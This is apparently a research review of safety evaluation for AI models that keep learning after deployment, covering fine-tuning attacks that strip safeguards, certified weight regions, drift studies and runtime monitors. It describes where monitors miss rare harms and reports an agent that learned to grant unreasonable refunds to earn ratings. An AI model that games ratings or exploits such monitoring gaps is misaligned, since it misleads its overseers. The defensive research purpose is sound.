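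On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but the five exceptions show that it isn't an upper limit. All the models came from one original model with 8 billion weights, so the pattern may differ for models built from others.

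### Measuring safety during fine-tuning

A test at the end of fine-tuning can't distinguish a model whose safeguards last 400 steps from one whose safeguards fail at step 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, address this by testing a model before fine-tuning and after every 100 steps, up to 500. Safety is one minus the accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They multiply the two at each check and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

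TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The reported scores are consistent with a time axis scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model's capability stays at 0.6 and its safety falls abruptly from 0.75 to 0.3. If the fall comes at step 400, the integral is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.396. If it comes at step 50, the integral is 0.207, although both models end with the same capability and safety. Multiplying capability by safety also prevents a model from scoring well by becoming useless. The TAR model had nearly perfect safety but very low capability, and came last of the 11 models. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another.

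The ranking is somewhat uncertain. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and the next four models scored between 0.316 and 0.334. Halving the number of examples per step changed one model's score by 0.022, more than the spread among those four. Each check also used only 100 questions per benchmark, so some of the temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed saw during fine-tuning could be noise.

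For a system that adapts in use, the lowest safety score at any point when the system might answer matters more than the integral, because users get answers from particular variants rather than from the average over a training run. The checks also need to be much closer together, since a procedure that takes between one and fifty steps would finish before *TamperTest*'s first check.

*TamperBench*, presented in August 2026, measures models only at the end of each run but searches far more widely. For each of its 21 models, including five with added defences, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while largely preserving the model's general ability. Smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone didn't protect them.

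### Do fine-tuning evaluations already cover adaptive systems?

These studies all test models after updates, but they search different sets of updates with very different budgets:

| Study | Starting point | Updates allowed | Search per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, near-final version | Any further training, with tools | Extended training in two fields, for an assumed budget in the millions of dollars |
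| Che and colleagues | 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Up to 16 steps on up to 128 examples | Six kinds of internal change |
| *TamperTest* | 11 open models | 500 steps with fixed settings | Four datasets, one run each |
| *TamperBench* | 21 open models | Eight kinds of fine-tuning with searched settings | 320 runs |

Evaluations that retrain a model without restriction arguably already cover test-time training. An evaluator with that freedom can make any update that a deployed procedure would make, so the worst unrestricted update must be at least as bad as the worst permitted one. Support for this kind of testing is also growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for example, recommends that evaluations before release include performance after hostile fine-tuning.

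The argument is correct about the true maximum, but no study measures that maximum. Each search finds only the worst of the cases it tries, so a narrow procedure could produce a worse case that the broad search missed.

For refusals, unrestricted tests err in the opposite direction and greatly overstate what a narrow procedure would do. In *TamperBench*, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85 across the malicious attacks but 0.35 when it trained only on harmless text, though the researchers searched for the worst settings in both cases. They also tried a weaker attack, with a cap on training length and only 2 percent harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength fine-tuning still brought every defended model in the comparison to 0.82 or more. An operator who looked only at the full-strength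 result would discard a defence that might work well within the limits of the service. The unrestricted test also can't help the operator choose between two procedures, because every model fails it.

One-off fine-tuning also tests only one update schedule. A tester who tried six of Zhao and colleagues' 24 schedules at random would have had a 75 percent chance of missing the worst one. Their experiment measured retrieval from long texts, so it doesn't show how much harmful behaviour would vary between schedules. To measure that, testers would have to vary the timing or order of updates.

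The argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a model remains far below a danger threshold after months of expert effort and millions of dollars of training, a few gradient steps on a user's document are unlikely to take it past that threshold. Operators can reasonably use such a study to decide how much more they need to search a procedure.

Even OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b did not try training the model on individual test problems. In that study, Wallace and colleagues trained it on a whole field, then tested it with fixed weights on problems kept out of training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues later trained the same model on the very problem it was trying to solve, which brought the large gain on the protein-structure task. That task was harmless and had an automatic score, which many dangerous tasks lack. Still, OpenAI's results don't measure how capable the model would be in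 a system that trains it on each problem it tries to solve.

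## Proving limits on what any permitted update can do

A search can miss the worst update, so an operator who wants a guarantee can restrict the weights instead. If every model in some region around the base weights provably meets a safety requirement, and the system always keeps the weights inside that region, the model will still meet the requirement no matter what data it trains on or in what order.

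### δ-safe updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turned this idea into a definition and an algorithm. They use a function φ(θ', x, y) to measure how badly a model with weights θ' violates the requirement on a query x with correct answer y. In their experiments, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. An adaptation procedure T is δ-safe if, for every dataset D,

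E[φ(T(θ, D; λ), x, y)] ≤ δ

E is the average over a fixed distribution of queries, such as the questions a customer-service model normally receives. If δ is 0.05, no dataset may push the model's average error on those questions above 5 percent.

The condition covers hostile datasets and the empty one. The empty dataset leaves the base model unchanged, so the base model must already meet the requirement. If it does, a procedure that never changes the weights also passes, because the definition doesn't require any learning.

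To make a procedure δ-safe, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a certified region, which is a connected region of weights that contains θ and in which every model has an average violation of at most δ. When a training update would move the weights outside this region, the system replaces them with the nearest weights inside it, a step called projection.

Projection works with any training method, learning rate or number of steps, including when the system keeps its updates. As long as the region stays fixed around the original weights, every variant meets the requirement, no matter how many updates came before it.

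### A linear example

Suppose a filter scores a message by multiplying each of two inputs by its own weight and adding the results, and blocks the message if the score is positive. The weights are (2, −1), and a harmful message has inputs (1, 1), so its score is 2 − 1 = 1. The filter must still block this message after any update.

If each weight may move by at most ε, the lowest possible score comes from reducing both weights:

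(2 − ε) + (−1 − ε) = 1 − 2ε

The score stays positive while ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.4, the certified region is a box where the first weight is between 1.6 and 2.4 and the second is between −1.4 and −0.6. Every filter in the box gives the message a score of at least 0.2.

Now suppose a user's data push the weights to (1.2, −1.5). The score would fall to −0.3, and the message would get through. Projection moves each weight to the nearest end of its range, without anyone having to inspect the user's data. This gives (1.6, −1.4) and a score of 0.2, so the filter still blocks the message.

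The same method catches the lopsided two-weight network, whose output jumped from 1 to 11.011 after one gradient step. Suppose the output at x = 1 must not exceed 2. Each weight can then move by up to 0.41 around the balanced weights (1, 1), but by only 0.098 around the lopsided weights (10, 0.1). The balanced model's step to (1.1, 1.1) stays inside its box and is left unchanged. The lopsided model's step to (10.01, 1.1) leaves its box, so projection cuts the second weight to 0.198, which gives an output of 1.98. Bakman and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the calculation uses the weights and not just the model's answers.

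### Finding a useful region

In a network with many layers, nobody can find the worst case by inspection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first choose a simple shape for the region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Projecting onto a box is easy because the system only has to clip each weight to its range.

Interval bound propagation then bounds the model's outputs over the whole box by carrying lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. For example, if a weight lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and its input lies between 0 and 3, their product lies between 0 and 7.2. For a classifier, if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, every model in the box answers that query correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

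The next step is to enlarge the box while the requirement still holds. The algorithm maximises

size of box − μ × (bound on average violation − δ)

The penalty μ rises when the bound exceeds δ, which pushes the box to shrink, and falls when the bound is below δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. A final check uses the true accuracy.

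A larger box is not always more useful, because it can grow in directions that the next task may not need. For example, a weight whose input is zero on every test query can move any distance without affecting the requirement. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best learning had appeared early. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and can choose the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

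The certificate also has to allow for testing on a sample of queries. If φ lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√[ln(1/β) / (2N)]

for N queries and a confidence of 1 − β. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 queries and 1.2 points for 10,000. To certify an error of at most 5 percent with 1,000 queries, the operator therefore needs a worst-case error of about 1.1 percent on the sample. The queries must be a random sample from the stated distribution. They should also have played no part in choosing the box, because otherwise the box may fit that sample unusually well.

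### How much the certified models could learn

The experiments used small networks or small parts of larger ones. One model, with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and a final dense layer, learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. For photographs, the researchers used ResNet18, a standard image network, but updated only its final layer after the first task. For hate speech and sentiment, they took embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from commercial and open models, kept those models fixed, and trained a single linear layer on top. The certificates for these language tests therefore cover only the few thousand weights in that layer, not the language models.

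The paper plots the certified minimum accuracies but doesn't list their values. In the language tests, they were high enough to be informative. In one of the photograph tests, the certified models were more accurate than models trained with established methods without a guarantee. The certified minimum was lower than those methods' accuracy, which is normal because the minimum describes the worst permitted update and most updates are much less harmful.

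The cost to new learning was clearest with the digits. The researchers certified a region after the first pair of digits and then measured accuracy on the second pair. They also tried freezing some of the weights, so that the box could extend further in the remaining directions. One version used a small sample from the second task, called a lookahead buffer, to decide which weights to leave free:

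| Choice of frozen weights | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| None frozen | 0.20 |
| 5% frozen, without lookahead | 0.39 |
| 50% frozen, with lookahead | 0.37 |
| 70% frozen, with lookahead | 0.53 |
| 82.5% frozen, with lookahead | 0.73 |
| 95% frozen, with lookahead | 0.07 |

Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for the best setting. Even an accuracy of 0.73 is low, since small unconstrained networks normally recognise more than 95 percent of such digits. A misleading lookahead sample can't break the guarantee, because it affects only the shape of the box. But the operator of a service that trains on whatever users paste in may not know what the model will need to learn.

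The linear layers on fixed embeddings lost less accuracy. On new tasks, they were sometimes slightly less accurate than an uncertified baseline and sometimes as accurate or more so. The extra computing time was also modest. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

If the model must preserve its performance on several earlier tasks, its weights have to stay in the overlap of all their regions. Each new requirement can only shrink this overlap, and the algorithm stops if nothing is left. Keeping some data from earlier tasks helps, because the system can then compute a new region around its current weights.

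### SafeAdapt and agents that must avoid hazards

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to reinforcement learning. In one test, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The holes then move, and the agent trains on the new layout. The researchers wanted it to remain safe on the old layout too.

They labelled an action as unsafe if it could lead straight into a hole. They required the agent's most probable action to be safe in every position with at least one unsafe action. This condition also has no useful gradient, so they put a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. If a position has two safe actions with a combined probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. With m safe actions,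 the limit is m/(m + 1).

The grid has a finite number of positions, so the researchers could check every one that mattered. Their certificate therefore needs no margin for sampling error and holds whatever route the agent takes. After each training step, SafeAdapt clips the weights to the certified box. The table compares it with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them. The figures are averages over repeated runs, in percent:

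| Grid and method | Hazardous positions handled safely, old layout | Safe trips, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, unrestricted | 88 | 10 | 100 |
| 4×4, EWC | 94 | 60 | 100 |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8×8, unrestricted | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| 8×8, EWC | 79 | 12 | 100 |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 88 |

A high average can mislead, as the 4×4 results show. After unrestricted training, the agent was safe in 88 percent of hazardous positions, but nine trips in ten still ended in a hole because the other 12 percent lay on its route. SafeAdapt prevented this without reducing success on the small grid, but with a 12-point loss of success on the large one.

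The guarantee covers only the old layout, so the agent could still fall into the new holes. It also holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so they could give an unsafe reply even if a safe one was more likely.

### Bounding the weights that training can reach

Some operators may not want to clip updates, or may want to know how much damage an attacker could do by altering part of the training data. For these cases, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region that contains every set of weights that training could produce. The method extends earlier work in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024).

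The calculation starts from the known initial weights. At each training step, it bounds the model's outputs and gradients for every weight setting reachable so far, adds the most that the altered examples could contribute, and widens the box of possible weights to match. If an attacker can replace an example with anything, the example's gradient can be arbitrarily large, so the training procedure must clip each entry to between −κ and κ.

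Suppose a batch has 100 examples, an attacker can replace one, κ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The replacement contributes at most 0.01 to the average gradient in either direction, so it moves each weight by at most 0.001 in that step. Later steps widen the box because the gradients of the other examples also change once the weights move.

How tight the box is depends on the effort spent on computing it. Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with only ten weights on 128 examples and let an attacker flip one label. The table gives the combined width of the ten ranges:

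| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole training run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact optimisation over the whole training run | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

The researchers also trained the model with every possible label flip. The exact limits were correct for each weight, meaning some flip reached them. The interval method gave a box 22 times as wide, but the exact method took almost 1,500 times as long, which makes it too slow for large networks.

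The interval method still gave useful results when only part of a network could change. In one test, the researchers updated the final layer of an eye-scan classifier so that it could recognise an additional disease. Each batch contained 6,000 images, half of them showing that disease. Once an attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch, the certified accuracy fell to that of the model before the update, so an operator could no longer prove that the update had improved the model.

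These bounds assume that the order of the data, the initial weights and the training settings stay fixed, so they cover only some of the permitted updates in a system that changes its learning rate or number of steps. They work best with large batches and short training. Test-time training is often short, but one user may supply the entire batch. In that case, k steps with clipped gradients can move each weight by up to kηκ. Ten steps with η = 0.01 and κ = 1 could move each weight of the linear filter by up to 0.1, so the harmful message would still score at least 0.8. An operator could prove this without projection, but a deep network may tolerate only much smaller changes.

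### Why the method does not yet cover large language models

Interval bounds become looser as networks grow, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a layer computes a value h between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts h from itself. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up over many layers. To keep the bounds useful, the algorithm must make the box very narrow in the early layers, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can effectively freeze those layers in a deep network.

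Language models are even harder to certify. Sosnin and colleagues found that interval bounds are especially loose for the loss normally used when a model chooses among many classes, and a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Size is another problem. The larger of Anisimov and colleagues' two networks has about 73,000 weights, while leading language models have more than a trillion. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that their framework can in principle handle models of any size, but they certified only small networks and final layers in their experiments. An operator could try to certify just the weights of a LoRA adapter. Fewer weights would then change, but the bounds would still have to pass through the rest of the network.

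Methods that do work on language models offer weaker assurance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe one that projects LoRA updates onto a "safety subspace", a set of directions associated with safe behaviour. This is also a projection, but no one has proved that every model in the subspace is safe. Keeping the first updates away from sensitive directions is not enough either, because the model can drift later, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes.

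A certificate also covers only the stated requirement, and only on average over the stated distribution of queries. If δ is 0.01 and one type of harmful request makes up 0.5 percent of queries, the model could answer every such request and still satisfy the certificate. An attacker could then send only requests of that type. Operators can reduce this risk by setting a separate requirement for each serious type of harm, but this makes the region smaller. They would also have to express "refuses harmful requests" as a score that software can bound over whole replies, which none of these experiments attempted. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict their environment, similarly notes that successful adaptation doesn't show that the updated model has kept all its earlier safety properties.

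If the region is too small for useful learning, the operator has to accept a higher δ, find tighter bounds or let the model learn less. The operator can also check each answer as the system produces it. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) proposes guarantees for individual calls to a network whose internal states change in use, and notes that the test-time adaptation methods in its comparison offer none. Alarms that run during use, such as those in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), can detect some failures but don't prevent the first one. For now, certified regions are most practical when only a small component learns, such as a content filter's final layer, and the operator can state exactly what that component must never forget.

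## Testing and monitoring models whose updates accumulate

A certified region covers any number of updates, but nobody has produced a useful one for a whole language model. An operator who keeps a model's updates therefore has to test how its behaviour changes over time and continue monitoring it after deployment.

### What changes without resets

Suppose a service trains its model on one of ten documents each day. If it resets the model every night, a tester has ten adapted variants to examine. If it keeps the updates, there are 100 possible update histories after two days and 10 billion after ten. Many of these histories may lead to similar behaviour, but the tester can't assume so. If every customer has a separate copy of the model, the copies also diverge, so a test result for one may not hold for another.

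The model's answers also influence what it learns next. A customer-service model that starts granting refunds more readily will probably get more refund requests, which then become its training data. Old logs can't reproduce this loop, because they record how users reacted to a different model's answers. An agent can shape its training data more directly by choosing which website to open or which tool to call.

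Testing can change the model too. As Chan and Barez pointed out, a system that learns from its conversations also learns from the tester's questions. To avoid this, the tester can test a copy of the current model with learning switched off, then delete the copy.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on trading agents that save lessons as text while their weights stay fixed. Each agent had five opportunities to update its notes. At the start and after each opportunity, the researchers tested the agent with a read-only copy of its notes on market episodes it never learned from. They also ran an agent through the same tasks without saving anything, which showed how much scores varied without learning. They then tested each learning agent with its notes switched off to see whether any gain came from the notes. For a model that keeps weight updates, the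 equivalent is to remove the accumulated adapter and test again.

### Mapping and forecasting behaviour

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should study a system's trajectory, the path of its behaviour over many updates that are not reset. Their argument covers systems that learn from the current conversation, from stored notes or by changing their weights. A system's full internal state is too large to compare from one week to the next, so they summarise it in a behavioural profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (how it tends to behave, such as how often it refuses).

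Ideally, someone would test the system after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when a system updates often and separately for each user, so they propose two more limited goals.

One goal, landscape characterisation, is to map the profiles that the system can reach. The evaluator estimates how often ordinary use leads to an undesirable profile, how easily an adversary could push a well-behaved copy into one, and how extreme the system's capabilities and propensities could become. The other goal, trajectory forecasting, is to predict the future profile of a single deployed copy from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. Landscape characterisation matters most for ordinary drift, because it lets the operator estimate how common problems will be, while forecasting matters most for attacks, because it can help the operator detect that someone is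 steering a particular copy.

For both goals, evaluators need example trajectories, which they would generate in a sandbox. They would run many copies of the system in parallel, each through a long series of sessions. The inputs could come from fixed scripts, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choices. Feedback could come from rules, simulated people, or the system's reflection on its own work. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, test each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then resume learning. With 200 copies, 50 sessions each, and a 500-question test at the start and after every tenth session, the tests would require 600,000 answers.

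The same runs would provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each record contains the system's state at one moment, the inputs that followed, and the profile that the evaluator measured later. The monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and the inputs. It might estimate, for example, a 30 percent chance that a copy's refusal rate will fall below 90 percent within ten sessions. If its estimates are well calibrated, this will happen to about 30 percent of the copies that receive that forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues have not built a sandbox or monitor for weight updates, but they point to one existing example of a predictive approach, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its prompt.

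A sandbox would also have to compress months of use into a shorter test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses Alex Mallen's point that testers may be able to give an agent a synthetic long-term memory as large as a real one, but that it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of work. The alternative is to test the real system at intervals after release, which costs a lot and finds problems only after users have encountered them.

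### Small differences and multiple end states

Forecasting depends on similar starting points leading to similar results. In a chaotic system they don't. Take the rule

x_new = 4x(1 − x)

and start one run at 0.300 and another at 0.301. After five steps the runs are still only about 0.02 apart, at 0.09 and 0.07. After eight steps they are at 0.45 and 0.72. The gap doubles per step on average until it can grow no further. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely therefore extends a useful forecast by only about three steps, even though the rule is completely known.

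Pacchiardi and colleagues think that learning systems could behave similarly, because their updates are complicated nonlinear functions of very many numbers. If so, two copies that differ by a single conversation could end up with very different profiles. Randomness in the updates wouldn't remove the problem, since random systems can also amplify small differences.

The second obstacle is that the map can miss an attractor, which is a state, or group of states, that a system moves toward from any nearby starting point. A system can have several. For example, a model's refusal rate might drift toward 95 percent whenever it is above 50 percent, and toward 5 percent whenever it is below. A thousand sandbox runs that start at 90 percent will all end near 95 percent, and none will reveal the other attractor. If a burst of unusual feedback then pushes one deployed copy down to 45 percent, that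 copy will drift to 5 percent and stay there after the feedback stops.

One pair of nearly identical copies that end up far apart is enough to show that forecasts can fail, and one run that settles in a new place is enough to show that there is another attractor. But no finite number of well-behaved runs can rule out either problem, because the next starting point or series of inputs might reveal it.

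Sampling can still show that such failures are rare, as it can for adapted variants that reset. But the result applies only to the kind of use the sandbox simulates, and an attacker will look for unusual inputs that a random sample is likely to miss.

### Design remedies and objections

Since testing can't rule these problems out, Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning rules that make them less likely. One option is a contractive rule, which always brings two copies closer together when they learn from the same data. For example, each step in the one-weight model from the discussion of update order covers a tenth of the distance to a target, so the gap between two copies falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 steps. But the effect of earlier lessons fades as quickly as the gap does, so the system becomes predictable partly because it forgets what it learned.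 Copies that learn from different data can still grow apart.

The system's own goals also affect how predictable it is. An agent that seeks novelty visits more of its possible states, which helps testers find hidden attractors but makes its path harder to forecast. An agent that tries to minimise surprise is more stable, but it may settle into a state that is hard to leave. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, so that it stops learning before forecasts become unreliable. Finally, they could add circuit breakers, which pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system or detects it approaching an unmapped region. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer these ideas as directions for research and test none of them. They also note that adoption would be voluntary and that market pressure may persuade only some developers.

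An output filter can block harmful text whatever the model has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect filters to keep stopping clearly harmful outputs, but to miss new capabilities and tendencies or detect them too late. This argument against relying on filters alone is stronger for some harms than others. A bomb recipe is just as recognisable whichever version of the model wrote it, but a habit of granting unjustified refunds is much harder to filter because each message looks normal and the problem appears only across many conversations.

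Fine-tuning a model or searching for harmful prompts before release could already count as mapping its possible behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but say that these tests ignore information about how people will use the particular system. In older online-learning research, a system learns a sequence of well-defined tasks and researchers test it fully after each one. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider this approach, but it doesn't scale to a general-purpose system that learns separately for every user.

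The most pessimistic objection is that every useful general-purpose learner will be chaotic or have hidden attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues can't refute this, but they propose to start measuring trajectories in today's systems, including chatbots with memory, to find out how often these problems occur.

### Drift and collapse in long runs

The clearest measurements of collapse come from image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled pictures. Lim and colleagues tested them on long streams in which one kind of image corruption gradually gives way to another. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a vision Transformer with and without ETA, a method that trains the model to be more confident in its own predictions:

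| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ETA, no resets | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| ETA, full resets at fixed intervals | 60.0 | 50.5 | 23.3 |
| ETA, Lim and colleagues' selective resets | 60.6 | 51.6 | 24.5 |

Adaptation without resets lowered accuracy on all three streams, but the same method improved accuracy on all three when resets were added, so the damage came from accumulated errors.

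A short test can also overstate the gain from updating. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues cycled a different classifier through the same four kinds of image 20 times. The unadapted model scored 32.5 percent. With ETA, accuracy was 41.2 percent on the first pass and 34.2 percent on the last. A tester who stopped after one pass would have reported a gain of 8.7 points, but by the last pass the gain had fallen to 1.7 points.

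*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on 256 batches of small images without resets and found no collapse. One of them, TENT, did slightly better when noisy images returned after 160 batches of other material, scoring 76.4 percent compared with 74.4 percent the first time. But 256 batches is a short run for this purpose, since Lim and colleagues followed some of their models for 110,000.

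Language models that train on their own work can drift as well. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let two 7-billion-weight models set themselves coding problems and learn from their attempts for 200 steps. They measured safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually. In related models, safety fell even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe replies from 59.5 to 62.8 percent, still below its original level.

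Agents that keep written notes can change faster. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise useful strategies over three rounds of software tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write risky code dropped from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised the rate to 66.9 percent. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memories, also found that agents became substantially less safe after biased updates, even with fixed safety instructions in the prompt. These agents' weights never changed, so the results are only indirect evidence about weight updates.

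Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, asking the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The size of the change is uncertain because each test had only ten questions, but a forecast based on the first 50 rounds would probably have predicted no change.

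Averages over many copies can hide this kind of failure. Lin and colleagues measured how much of a skill their trading agents lost after learning unrelated ones. Performance fell in 20.8 percent of cases with a method called SkillOpt and in 23.6 percent for an agent that saved no notes, so a tester who counted only how often performance fell would have preferred SkillOpt. But when SkillOpt's performance fell, the loss was almost twice as large. In the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt lost an average of 12.7 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 7.5 for the agent without notes.

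### Monitoring the average error

Once a system is in service, the operator has to decide whether a rise in errors is real. Repeated checks make this harder. If an operator runs an independent test every day, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50 percent after two weeks.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, solves this problem for classifiers that keep changing. Let R_k(θ_k) be the error rate of the model after its kth update on the data arriving at that time. The running risk after t updates is

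R̄_t = [R_1(θ_1) + R_2(θ_2) + … + R_t(θ_t)] / t

The operator averages the error users have experienced so far, across batches that were each served by a different model. The operator then compares this average with the original model's error on familiar data plus a tolerance ε, which is the amount of extra error the operator will accept.

Both error rates have to be estimated from samples. For the original model, the operator calculates an upper bound U from labelled examples. For the running risk, the operator calculates a lower bound L_t that is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at every step of the run simultaneously with a stated probability. An ordinary confidence interval makes that promise for only one planned check. The monitor raises an alarm when

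L_t > U + ε

An alarm means that the lower bound on the running risk is above the upper bound on the acceptable limit. Schirmer and colleagues allowed a 17.5 percent chance that the lower bound would fail at some point and a 2.5 percent chance that the upper bound would. If the running risk never exceeds the limit, the probability of any false alarm is therefore at most 20 percent, however long monitoring lasts and however often the operator checks.

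Suppose U is 15 percent and ε is 5 percentage points, so the limit is 20 percent. The model errs on 12 percent of inputs for 40 batches, then on 50 percent. The running risk passes the limit after 11 bad batches. If the lower bound L_t is 4 points below the running risk, the alarm comes after 19 bad batches, when the running risk is 24.2 percent and L_t is 20.2 percent.

The monitor is slower to raise an alarm after a long period of good service. If the same deterioration came after 400 good batches, the running average risk wouldn't pass 20 percent until 107 bad batches later, so even a perfect estimate of it couldn't trigger the alarm sooner. An operator could restart the average periodically, but would have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

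This version of the monitor needs the correct answer for each input, which an operator rarely has in service. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability it gives to its preferred answer. The monitor flags every prediction whose uncertainty is above a threshold. For a simple right-or-wrong score, it then uses the bound

average error ≥ share flagged − share of original test examples flagged despite being right

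If the monitor flags 40 percent of current predictions and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the original examples, the average error is at least 32 percent. This holds as long as the share of all predictions that are correct but flagged hasn't grown by more than the share that are wrong but not flagged. Adaptation often makes models more confident, so the monitor recalculates its threshold after each update by running the new model on 1,000 labelled examples from before release.

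In experiments with four adaptation methods, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when the researchers added severe noise to images. It raised no alarm on ordinary images, or on a set of satellite images where errors rose but stayed within the limit. The researchers also set one model's learning rate so high that the model collapsed and assigned every image to the same class. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own uncertainty.

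For methods that adapt only the final layer, the uncertainty-based bound was too loose and the monitor missed severe damage. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest typical example of a class worked better. An operator can't easily discover such a failure while the model is in use, because checking the assumption behind the bound requires correct answers for the current data.

The monitor also tracks average errors in classifiers rather than rare harms in language models. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the share of dangerous answers could rise from 0.1 to 5 percent without triggering an alarm. A much smaller tolerance would require far more data to make the bounds tight enough. The model's uncertainty may also be a poor indicator of harm, because a model that has lost its safeguards may answer a harmful request with complete confidence.

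### Checking the model before and after one update

Antonelli and colleagues propose a direct check for weakened safeguards. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each paired with the opening words of an answer that complies, and measures the model's perplexity on these openings before and after an update. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so a sharp drop means the update has made compliance more likely.

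For each question, the provider subtracts the perplexity after the update from the perplexity before it. It then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. If perplexity falls by 12 on average with a standard deviation of 15, the score is 0.8. The researchers set a separate threshold for each of four models, ranging from 0.56 to 0.91, and that score would have triggered a warning for three of them. The provider doesn't have to read the user's training data, and the check adds only two passes through the test texts.

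The researchers tried the check on models that had taken five LoRA steps on a few examples, either harmful or harmless. In the final test, which used 49 harmful and 50 harmless requests per model, it caught every harmful request and wrongly flagged at most one harmless request (2 percent) per model. With only 49 harmful requests, the check could still miss up to 6 percent of similar requests, at 95 percent confidence.

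Antonelli and colleagues did not test the check against opponents who adapt to it, and they don't expect it to be enough on its own. They evaluated it only on updates from supplied examples, so it might miss the milder loss of safety that can follow training on an ordinary prompt.

Their systems reset after each request, so every update starts from the base model. If a service keeps its updates, comparing each version only with the previous one could miss slow drift, because many small changes can add up without any of them reaching the threshold. The operator should therefore also compare the current version with the last one that passed a full evaluation.

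### When to test again and what to restore

An alarm or a failed check should lead to a full test of the current model. *Towards Safe World Models* uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system. Operators also need scheduled tests, because monitors miss some problems, and the interval between tests limits how long an undetected problem can last. In the customer-service simulation, the agent could have behaved badly for up to ten rounds before anyone noticed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, recommends putting most new information into memory. Weight updates should be less frequent and come with regression tests, which check that the system can still do what it did before.

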